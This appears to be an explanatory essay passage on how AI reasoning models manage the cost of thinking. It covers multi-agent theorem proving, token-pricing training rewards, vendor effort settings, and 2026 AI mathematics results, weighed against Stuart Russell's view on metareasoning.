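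The work took dozens of agents 11 days and about six billion tokens, and the finished proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from the Columbia University laboratory that developed the software for the successful attempt, adds that the agents had duplicated one another's work. The agents were capable and had plenty of computing power, but they lacked organization.

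The software, Prove2Me, kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it would follow from. Agents could split a statement, look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on, and search for results they could reuse. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though a researcher sometimes set priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

The agents checked one another in different ways. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument, but another agent worked through a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. The calculation revealed an error that the general argument had missed, which is a practical reason to combine different kinds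 of thinking.

The agents greatly overestimated the effort their work would take, whereas models in the exam-planning tests had underestimated how much reasoning they would need. On the fifth morning, the agents allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening. Another step, which they expected to take weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes, mainly because a proof that the agent had already written contained the hard part in another form. The agents revised the plan as they went, so these errors did little visible damage.

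In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. It took 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. One agent led 999 helpers, and they shared their work through two general-purpose tools, a database and a common file store.

| Decision | First run | Second run |
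|---|---|---|
| What to prove | People | People |
| The overall route | Agents followed a published proof | People gave a one-sentence sketch and 59 intermediate statements |
| How to divide the work | Agents, by splitting statements | The lead agent, as people had instructed |
| What to do next | Agents, using Prove2Me's graph, with occasional priorities from a researcher | The lead assigned work, and agents claimed tasks in the database |
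| How to prove each statement | Agents | Agents |
| Whether a proof was valid | Lean | Lean |

The speed of the second run doesn't show that the agents had become better organizers. They ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, as well as the list of intermediate statements, which already divided the problem into parts. The surrounding software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue. Still, the first team had depended on software designed for formalizing mathematics, while the second managed with a database and largely worked out for itself how to use it.

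Lean can check the proof without relying on Anthropic's word, but the account of who decided what comes from the company. The task was also unusually well suited to this way of organizing agents. Its goal was exact, the argument was already known to work, and the agents could check each piece separately, so a mistake in one piece rarely spoiled work on the others.

### What a useful controller means for Russell's claim

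The gains that Dahal and colleagues found from using a separate controller show that frontier models in 2026 still left some of their ability unused when they organized long tasks in the ordinary way. If the models had already managed their thinking perfectly, the controller would only have wasted calls. Instead, they stopped early, started again when they could have built on earlier work, and accepted their own answers too readily.

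This supports Russell's view of what was difficult, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the ability to do it. The controller was the same model as the workers, without any further training. It could already propose different kinds of work, judge the results and decide what each worker needed to know, but people had to supply the routine that made it do so consistently. The simpler agent also delegated work and combined results, and it scored within a few points of the controller on most of the benchmarks.

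A separate controller does not in principle count against a machine either, because under bounded optimality the best program for a given machine may well keep control separate from the rest of the work. People also manage long projects better with notes, plans and colleagues who check their work. To meet the requirement of learning, however, the machine must find such an arrangement itself. If developers train models on long tasks and reward the final result, the models may learn to do what a controller would make them do. Adding a controller should then bring little benefit.

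Russell wrote that an architecture as simple as AlphaGo's could not work in the real world. Reasoning models now produce complex and varied activity from a simple basic operation. In the systems with controllers, though, people still designed part of that activity, including the control stages, the shared memory and the division between leader and helpers.

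## Can a model be made to count the cost of thinking?

A model trained on outcome reward alone isn't penalized for writing more tokens. Researchers have tried several ways to change this. In the simplest, they ask the model for a certain length. In the most ambitious, they reward it for how much its thinking improved the answer, minus a penalty for the tokens it used.

### Asking for a certain length

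Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to obey instructions such as "Think for 2,000 tokens". They added an instruction of this kind to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, with a random target between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and used this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

With α at 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. A right answer after 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 if the target was 1,000, but only 0.4 if the target was 3,000. This trains a model to write the requested number of tokens, even when it has already solved the problem.

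A second version treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

reward = α × (maximum length − actual length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1

A correct answer that uses the whole allowance earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. This is closer to a penalty for added length, although the reward stops rising once the answer is short enough to earn 1.

On mathematics, the model's average length was within about 3% of the target. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than an untrained method that cut the reasoning off at the limit. It also adapted its reasoning to the length, using words associated with checking and correction about twice as often in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. The version with a maximum length was as accurate as a similar model trained without length instructions.

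The South Korean company Naver soon adopted the method. It trained its reasoning model with both rewards and used limits of up to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). But someone still has to choose the limit, and choosing well requires knowing how much thinking the question is worth.

### Charging for tokens and rewarding improvement

De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation into a training reward:

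reward = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × l(z)

- x is the question, y is the right answer and z is the chain of thought.
- π(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing the chain of thought.
- π(y | x) is the probability that it gives the right answer without any reasoning.
- l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and γ is the price per token.

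The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helped, and the third is a penalty for its length. Suppose a model writes a short chain and a long chain for each of two questions. The table shows how the size of the penalty changes each chain's reward.

| Question and chain | Chance of a right answer, before and after | Reward with no price | Reward at 0.0005 per token | Reward at 0.005 per token |
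|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, 600 tokens | 40% → 80% | 0.69 | 0.39 | −2.31 |
| Moderate, 1,500 tokens | 40% → 95% | 0.86 | 0.11 | −6.64 |
| Hard, 600 tokens | 5% → 10% | 0.69 | 0.39 | −2.31 |
| Hard, 1,500 tokens | 5% → 80% | 2.77 | 2.02 | −4.73 |

Training reinforces the chain that scores above the average for its question. With no penalty per token, training reinforces the long chain for both questions. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, it reinforces the short chain for the moderate question and still the long one for the hard question. With a penalty of 0.005, it reinforces the short chain for both, although the short chain hardly helps with the hard question.

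This reward differs from the theory because it uses a logarithm. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% earns as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, although the second improvement adds eight times as many right answers. The reward also depends on knowing the right answer, so the model can't calculate it for a new question and has to rely on habits that earned high rewards in training.

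De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards and trained the original model to imitate them. They repeated this for five rounds. They used two Llama models not trained as reasoning models, so the chains were only a few hundred tokens long. The table compares their method with STaR, which selects chains only by whether the answer is right. It gives results for the smaller model, which has three billion parameters.

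| Test | Average tokens, STaR → with a price | Saving | Accuracy score, STaR → with a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 121 → 77 | 36% | 66.6 → 71.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 130 → 91 | 30% | 52.5 → 55.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 260 → 184 | 29% | about 27 → about 32 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 380 → 330 | 13% | 43.6 → 41.3 |
| Average | 223 → 171 | 23% | 47.4 → 50.1 |

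The researchers rescaled the accuracy scores, presumably to allow for guessing, and the two GSM8K scores can be inferred from the overall averages. The eight-billion-parameter model used 32% fewer tokens, and its average score rose from 61.9 to 63.5. Several of the accuracy differences are within the margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that the models saved tokens without becoming less accurate on average.

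A model can use fewer tokens by being briefer about everything, without judging when thinking is worthwhile. To test for this judgment, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones when trained with a token penalty, compared with 34% fewer when trained with STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36% with either method, so although the penalty made it briefer, it did not make it more selective.

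The size of the length penalty, γ, may help explain this. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ to 0.1. If the formula counts single tokens, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 99% would justify only 46 tokens. Training could still work, because it compares each chain with others for the same question, but it would usually select chains by length.

### Learning which questions to skip

When several questions share a budget, thinking longer about one leaves less for the others, so nobody has to choose a penalty for thinking. But the models in the exam study mostly worked through the questions in the printed order. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters specifically to work under a shared budget.

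Each exam had three mathematics questions and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model had to take the questions in order but could skip any. Before each one, it wrote a cost level, which stood for fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, more than 512, or a decision to skip.

Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions, each labelled with the number of tokens it used. If the model failed a question at every attempt, they labelled the question as one to skip. They then used reinforcement learning on whole exams. The model earned a point for a question only if it answered correctly and had predicted the correct level of token use.

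The table gives average scores out of three on exams that placed harder questions earlier. The model had not trained with the 512-token budget.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Imitation with cost levels and skipping | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| The same two stages, but without cost levels | 1.19 | 0.68 |

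The last row shows that the model didn't need to predict costs to do well with the budget it had trained on. Training with a shared limit was enough, and the predictions seem to have lowered the score slightly, but they helped when the budget was suddenly halved. At 512 tokens, the trained model also did better than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.49.

The predicted level of thinking was right 87% to 92% of the time, whereas models in TRIAGE often exceeded the amounts they had planned. But Zhao and colleagues' reward encourages a model to write as much as it predicted, so accurate predictions don't show that the model can estimate how much thinking a question needs.

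The trained model earned about 38% of the available points with 4,096 tokens, almost the same as with 1,024. The remaining questions may have been too hard for such a small model, however many tokens it used, or it may have learned to skip questions that it could have solved with more time. Skipping is final in this method, so the model can't make a brief attempt and then decide whether to continue.

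### A second model that watches the first

The best stopping point varies between attempts at the same question, so Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a separate four-billion-parameter model, the controller, to follow the reasoning as it develops. At the end of a paragraph, the controller can let the reasoning model continue or prompt it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. The controller doesn't supply any part of the solution, and training changes only the controller.

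For each question, Wen and colleagues collected several attempts and rewarded them as follows:

reward = 1 + 0.5 × e for a right answer, and −1 for a wrong one

Here e is 1 for the shortest correct attempt and 0 for the longest, and it falls linearly with length in between. If three correct attempts take 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

Because e compares attempts only with one another, the penalty per token varies from question to question. If two correct attempts take 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, their rewards still differ by 0.5, even though the shorter one saves only 10 tokens. Wrong answers get a reward of −1 at any length, so the reward doesn't encourage the controller to stop early on a problem it can't solve.

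Across four tests in mathematics and science, the controller raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 from 53.3% to 59.0%, while the model wrote 47% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 54% fewer tokens. The token counts exclude the controller's computation, but Wen and colleagues report that total waiting time also fell.

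The controller mostly learned not to intervene. On the hardest of five levels of competition problems, it let the reasoning continue 0.6% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. It told the model to finish in 15% of its decisions on the easiest problems and 5% on the hardest. Larger general-purpose models were worse controllers. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, the seven-billion-parameter model wrote even fewer tokens, but its accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, whereas the trained controller raised it to 88.0%.

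### Rewarding good answers at every stage

Training can also encourage a model to reach a good answer early without charging for tokens. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, drew on the idea of anytime algorithms. The researchers cut each chain of thought at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and had the model answer from what it had written so far. They then maximized

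J = E[Σ P(b) × r(b)]

where r(b) is the average accuracy of the answers after b tokens and P(b) is the probability that the budget will be b.

Suppose the four budgets are equally likely. A chain that supports the right answer from 2,000 tokens onwards gets a reward of 1, while one that does so only from 6,000 onwards gets 0.5. Each delay of 2,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.25, or 0.000125 per token on average. Ordinary outcome reward would give both chains 1.

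The method also makes it easier to tell which thoughts helped. It credits tokens written before the model found the answer for the success that followed, and gives little credit to tokens written afterwards, because the answer was already right. But it doesn't penalize those later tokens as long as the answer stays right, so the reward mainly encourages the model to find the answer sooner and only weakly encourages it to stop.

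Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They measured its accuracy on five benchmarks, both with the full budget of 8,000 tokens and as an average over 32 token budgets.

| Training | Accuracy averaged over 32 budgets | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 43.0% | 50.7% |
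| New method, rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, rewarded at all four budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Rewarding earlier answers accounted for only about a third of the improvement over ordinary training. The rest came from other changes, including training the model to give the best possible answer from unfinished reasoning.

In this setup, a chain that reaches the right answer and later abandons it earns less, because its answers at later cuts are wrong. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) makes the penalty explicit. Its reward is positive when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer, negative when it makes a correct answer wrong, and zero when it changes nothing. This directly penalizes harmful overthinking, but leaves other parts of the reward to deal with reasoning that is merely useless.

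### Why no single price is right

If the reward favors brevity too strongly, a model learns to stop while more thinking would still help. Suppose that, under MetaCtrl's reward, continuing would certainly produce the right answer, but as the longest successful attempt, which earns 1. Stopping now earns 1.5 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The controller should then stop only if its present answer is at least 80% likely to be right. If the bonus for brevity doubles from 0.5 to 1, stopping with a right answer earns 2, and the threshold falls to about 67%.

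Wen and colleagues tried this change in an experiment. The table gives the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Test | No controller | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.2% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| AMC | 73.5% | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.6% | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 30.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.8% | 42.4% | 37.5% |

Accuracy fell on every test when the bonus doubled. Among the mathematics tests, it fell least on MATH-500, where the model already solved most problems. The size of the fall on the AIME is doubtful, because the score also dropped, to 40.7%, when the researchers instead raised the basic reward for a right answer. That change should protect accuracy. The other tests still support the same conclusion.

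Qi and colleagues tried two other length penalties, one of them taken from *L1*. Both shortened the reasoning but also lowered accuracy and made training unstable.

Even a well-chosen penalty on tokens suits only some users, because the right penalty depends on what a right answer is worth. Suppose 10,000 more tokens cost ten cents and raise the chance of a right answer by two percentage points. If a right answer is worth $1, the improvement is worth two cents and the model should stop. For another user with the same question and model, a right answer may be worth $1,000, so the improvement is worth $20 and the model should continue. In these methods, researchers fix the penalty during training, so a user with more at stake can't change it. *L1* lets users specify a number of tokens, but they are more likely to know how much the answer matters.

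The habits may also not carry over to new tasks. The model in *L1* missed its target length by about 3% in mathematics but by 20% to 40% on tests of law, science and general knowledge. De Sabbata and colleagues tested their models on MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, which they had not used in training. Compared with STaR, the smaller model used 36% fewer tokens and its score rose from 27.0 to 29.5. The larger model used 28% fewer, but its score fell from 40.2 to 36.4.

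All these experiments used questions with known answers, and most used small models. An agent that searches the web or runs software would also need a penalty for using those tools, as De Sabbata and colleagues point out. With a penalty on text alone, the agent might learn to replace thinking with actions that use more resources.

### Who decides in commercial models?

In early 2025, users who wanted to control a model's thinking often had to set a token budget. De Sabbata and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example, and Qi and colleagues mention a similar budget in Google's Gemini 2.5. The model can still decide how to use the tokens and whether to finish early, but users have to set the budget before they know how much reasoning the question needs.

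A company can make this choice for its users with a router, a program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. But a router that chooses before the reasoning begins can't take account of how the reasoning is going, and the chosen model still has to decide when to stop.

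Companies then began to replace token budgets with named levels of effort. Starting with Gemini 3, released in November 2025, Google recommended thinking levels instead of a number of tokens. According to maju-tech's blog post *LLM Reasoning Modes (2/6)* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accepted a thinking budget, although the company advised against it, and Opus 4.7 and later versions rejected it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says the old budget has no direct replacement.

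Instead, the model decides for each request whether to think and how much, according to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*. It may answer a simple factual question immediately and reason at length about a difficult bug. Developers can still switch thinking off in Opus 4.7 and 4.8, as AWS's *Adaptive thinking* explains, but not in Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. Adaptive thinking is also always on in Claude Fable 5.2.

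Users can still influence the decision. Anthropic's *Effort*, in a version from November 2026, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so the same level can produce a short answer to one question and a long one to another. Developers can also set a hard limit on total output, or tell the model in the prompt to think carefully or answer directly.

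OpenAI offers a similar choice, with levels that range from none to max depending on the model. Within a level, its models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. The default amount of reasoning has not risen steadily. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, models before GPT-5.1 used medium effort unless a developer chose otherwise, whereas GPT-5.1 did no reasoning by default. By November 2026, developers could not turn reasoning off entirely in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but they still could in GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model.

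| Arrangement | Who makes the main choice | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking budget | The user sets a maximum number of tokens | How to use them and whether to stop early |
| Router | The company's software selects a model | How long to reason, if the router selects a reasoning model |
| Effort setting | The user selects a general level | How much to reason about each question at that level |
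| Adaptive thinking | The model, guided by the effort setting | Whether to reason at all, how much, and when to stop |

The newer effort levels fit the theory better than token budgets do. The user knows what is at stake, and the model has access to the problem and its own progress. An effort level lets the user convey the stakes without guessing how much thinking the problem will need. Low effort in effect means that extra tokens must improve the answer more to be worth using.

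However, an effort level is only a rough guide to how much a model should think. It isn't expressed in money or in the value of a right answer, and the same level name can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. The companies also don't explain in their guides how they trained their models to respond to it. Anthropic advises developers to try several levels on their own tasks and to use higher ones only where they have measured an improvement. It warns that max often brings only a small gain over xhigh for Claude Fable 5.2, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort in long agent tasks. People therefore still have to find out how much thinking is worthwhile on average, while the model distributes it among individual requests.

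For agents, effort affects more than the length of a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks, and how far it continues before consulting the user. At lower effort, the model tends to ask the user for information rather than use tokens to find it. This may reduce the bill, but it takes up the user's time, which the price per token does not include.

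## Did AI progress need this breakthrough?

Russell expected that AI would need a better way of managing its thinking to match human abilities. By autumn 2026 AI systems had solved some famous open problems in mathematics, although researchers were still finding that models used too many tokens or chose badly what to work on. There are three ways to explain this. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought may have been the missing breakthrough. Developers may not have needed the breakthrough, because computation became cheap enough for crude control to work. Or it may still be missing, and present systems achieve less than they could with it.

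### Did reinforcement learning supply the missing idea?

The best evidence that AI progress needed this breakthrough comes from R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the AIME rose about fivefold during training, although its network did not grow. Training used a lot of computation, but the model also had to learn to use its longer answers well.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two 4.5-hour sessions, like the human contestants, and could not use tools or the internet. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had set out a few months earlier to train a model to think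 on its own for hours.

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because a program could not easily check them. OpenAI's team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on such tasks without relying on formal proof checkers, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. This weakens the objection that models can learn to control their thinking only where a program can check the answer, although a proof is still much easier to judge than most everyday decisions. The model also reported that it could not solve the sixth problem. This is useful behaviour in a system that has to decide when to stop, but it is only one case.

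### A sceptical prediction from early 2025

On 13 February 2025, five months before the olympiad, the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth published *My model of what is going on with LLMs* on the forum LessWrong. Wyeth (2025) argued that language models had "never done anything important", such as proving a theorem that anyone cared about, and expected that human-level AI would require more conceptual insights, probably over decades.

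In the discussion below the essay, Wyeth did not expect long chains of reasoning sampled from a language model to work. A model trained to predict text learns to write what is likely to come next, which may not be what helps solve the problem. Choosing useful tokens would take a kind of goal-directed thinking, and Wyeth suspected that nobody knew how to train it effectively. This is close to the gap Russell described in 2019.

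Another reader asked about reasoning models, which already existed. Wyeth replied that reinforcement learning would make models better coding assistants but would not enable them to make discoveries on their own. When someone asked about a model becoming the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, Wyeth said a correct and at least somewhat novel result "would completely change my mind".

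Such results arrived within about a year and a half. Marcus reports in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* that in May 2026 OpenAI used a reasoning model to help find a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. By early August an OpenAI model had made progress on ten more open problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space. The prediction that long reasoning would not lead to discoveries was therefore wrong by the test Wyeth had accepted.

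Part of Wyeth's broader argument still holds. Wyeth suspected that language models also couldn't keep learning across interactions or plan coherently over long periods. A model can solve a well-defined mathematical problem without remembering what it learned in earlier interactions.

### A new idea or more of the old ones?

If the breakthrough did arrive, it is debatable how much of it was conceptual. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had been asking models to write out their reasoning since 2022. *Big-Math* (2025), which describes a set of math problems for training models, cites OpenAI's finding that scaling up reinforcement learning was very effective at improving reasoning. Wei, by contrast, said the olympiad result came from "breaking new ground" rather than from a narrow method designed for one task.

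A reply to Wyeth helps explain why reinforcement learning, an old method, suddenly worked. Wyeth had pointed out that it was historically difficult. A reader called p.b. answered that the difficulty came from training systems from scratch, whereas a language model may already know how to carry out each step. In that case, reinforcement learning only has to teach it to combine the steps.

Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 1% of the time will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so outcome reward will almost never have a success to reinforce. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time will succeed about once in 35 attempts. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation, as its smaller models did not improve meaningfully on the AIME.

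The advance depended on both scale and a change of method. Large base models produced successful chains of reasoning often enough for training to reward them, but predicting more text alone had not made DeepSeek's base model reason as well as R1-Zero. Russell was right that a bigger version of the same system would not be enough. But the added idea, rewarding successful chains, was much simpler than a theory of how to organize varied mental activity, and its main components were already familiar.

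### Ten thousand agents and one prompt

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is the best evidence that abundant computation could make up for crude control. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest effort. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of them, and they set groups of agents to work on all that were still open.

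The agents ran on an unreleased model. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity. In this singularity, the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

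The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on this problem, or an average of 13 million each. That is tiny compared with the number of possible arguments. If a proof took only 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. No feasible amount of computation could find a proof by choosing steps at random, so the agents must have ignored nearly all the possibilities without examining them. Their ability to do this is partly knowledge of mathematics rather than control of thinking, but the two are hard to separate in a model that uses one network for both.

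The allocation of effort among problems and groups was crude, and people did much of it. OpenAI's staff told some groups to look for a proof that solutions always stay smooth and others to look for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

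Moving the agents was a good example of metareasoning, because the Euler result raised the expected value of more work on Navier–Stokes. The staff had also learned from the rumours that hard problems of this kind might now be within reach. The rumours were about the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had worked on related problems with AI tools for almost a year. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on their work, while OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release.

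A month later, OpenAI showed that a model could solve many open problems without such a large team. On 6 October the company released results on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most followed one fixed procedure.

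*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies about 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most of the others are general proofs, which require more than trying cases. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood their new ideas could use them elsewhere.

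These results make it hard to argue that AI needed a general solution to metareasoning before it could do original mathematics. Control over reasoning may still have mattered, because a single agent working from one prompt has to choose its own lemmas, checks and changes of approach. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't examine how the model made those choices in the others.

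### What each solution cost

The difference between capability and efficiency is clearest in the costs. OpenAI estimated in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the tokens needed to solve the ten problems it announced that summer would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, puts the cost at $2,000 per problem and notes that OpenAI did not say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems.

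OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that these tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the October results cost $100 to $1,000 each, based on an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

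| Work | Cost of the successful attempts | Cost including failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems, summer 2026 | About $200 per problem | About $10,000 per solution, if OpenAI tried 500 |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About $6.5 million | About $15 million, including all the other problems |
| 372 problems, October 2026 | $100–$1,000 per result | About $1,100–$11,000 per result |

For the summer and October results, the last column assumes that a failed attempt took as much time as a successful one, which may be far from true. A model that managed its effort well would abandon hopeless problems early, while one that managed it badly might spend longer on its failures than on its successes. The time spent on the roughly 3,600 problems without a result would therefore be one of the most useful measures of how well the model managed its effort, but the three-hour average covers only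 the results.

Even wasteful reasoning can be worth its cost when the answer is valuable. Guan and colleagues found that about 64% of the reasoning tokens in their tests came after the model's accuracy had peaked. If the same share of the Navier–Stokes tokens had been unnecessary, perfect stopping would have given OpenAI the same proof for about $2.3 million instead of $6.5 million. The view that developers bypassed the problem is persuasive here, since a company that can pay nearly three times the necessary amount doesn't have to wait for better control.

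The argument is weaker for less important questions and for people with less money. Scientific American describes a test of ten research problems in which some systems that combined several models cost almost $1,000 to run and still gave a wrong answer. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid worried that grant proposals would start to include large budgets for tokens. Knowing when to give up matters a great deal to someone who can afford only one such attempt.

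### Russell's view in 2026

Russell thought important ideas were still missing. In a German newspaper interview in January 2026, he said reasoning models were closer to general AI than plain language models but probably not enough. He declined to name the new ideas. His gut feeling was that the necessary breakthroughs had about a 25% chance of arriving before the AI investment bubble burst.

He described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that systematically work through many possible steps of thought. This fits tree-search systems such as CoT²-Meta but not R1-Zero, whose network determined when to backtrack or stop. The difference matters because people design the control scheme in a classical search algorithm, while R1-Zero learned from rewards how to control its reasoning.

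Russell gave a deeper objection on the AI Futures podcast the following month. According to a written summary of the episode, *Stuart Russell: We're Still Several Major Breakthroughs Away from AGI* (2026), he said the field had concentrated since 2012 on training circuits, although programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits". He rejected the idea that larger language models would be enough, and also the later idea of having reasoning models explore more paths.

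A circuit sends signals through a fixed set of parts, so one built to add eight-digit numbers has no parts for a ninth digit. A program can repeat a step as often as a problem requires, which lets it add numbers of any length by applying the same rule to one column after another.

A language model resembles a circuit while it computes a single token, because the signal passes through a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought removes this limit. A network with 60 layers can perform 60 layer operations in sequence for one token and 600,000 over a chain of 10,000 tokens. The researcher Abram Demski, replying to Wyeth, therefore described reasoning models as "in some sense Turing-complete", meaning that they could carry out any computation a program can, given enough time and memory. Reasoning models can also write ordinary programs and run them with tools.

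This answers the objection that reasoning models can't represent programs, but not the objection that they learn or execute them badly. A model that makes one uncorrected error every 10,000 steps on average would complete a 10,000-step procedure without error only about 37% of the time. Such errors may help explain why models failed at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles but could write programs that solved them. According to the podcast summary, Russell also objected that AI may need billions of examples to learn what a person can learn from four or five. Letting a model think for longer does not directly solve that problem.

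None of this shows that Russell still saw managing thinking as the main obstacle. His objections in 2026 were about how machines represent and learn knowledge, a different item on his original list.

### Where better control would still help

Most of the evidence that poor control limits present systems comes from cases in which a model does better after someone tells it to try harder. Scientific American describes a prompt for an unsolved mathematical problem. It included instructions to delegate work to as many as 64 agents, not to dismiss the problem just because nobody had solved it, and to "Spend at least 8 hours on this" before thinking of giving up. A system that could judge the value of further work would not need a person to set that minimum.

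Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a more controlled test in the newsletter *Import AI*. An agent has to work out how an unknown material conducts heat. It starts with one experiment and a simulator, and can run up to four more experiments, with limits on its computation and number of actions. The simulator may omit some of the physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and the agent has to discover this. When the simulator was missing physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models succeeded only at their highest reasoning setting.

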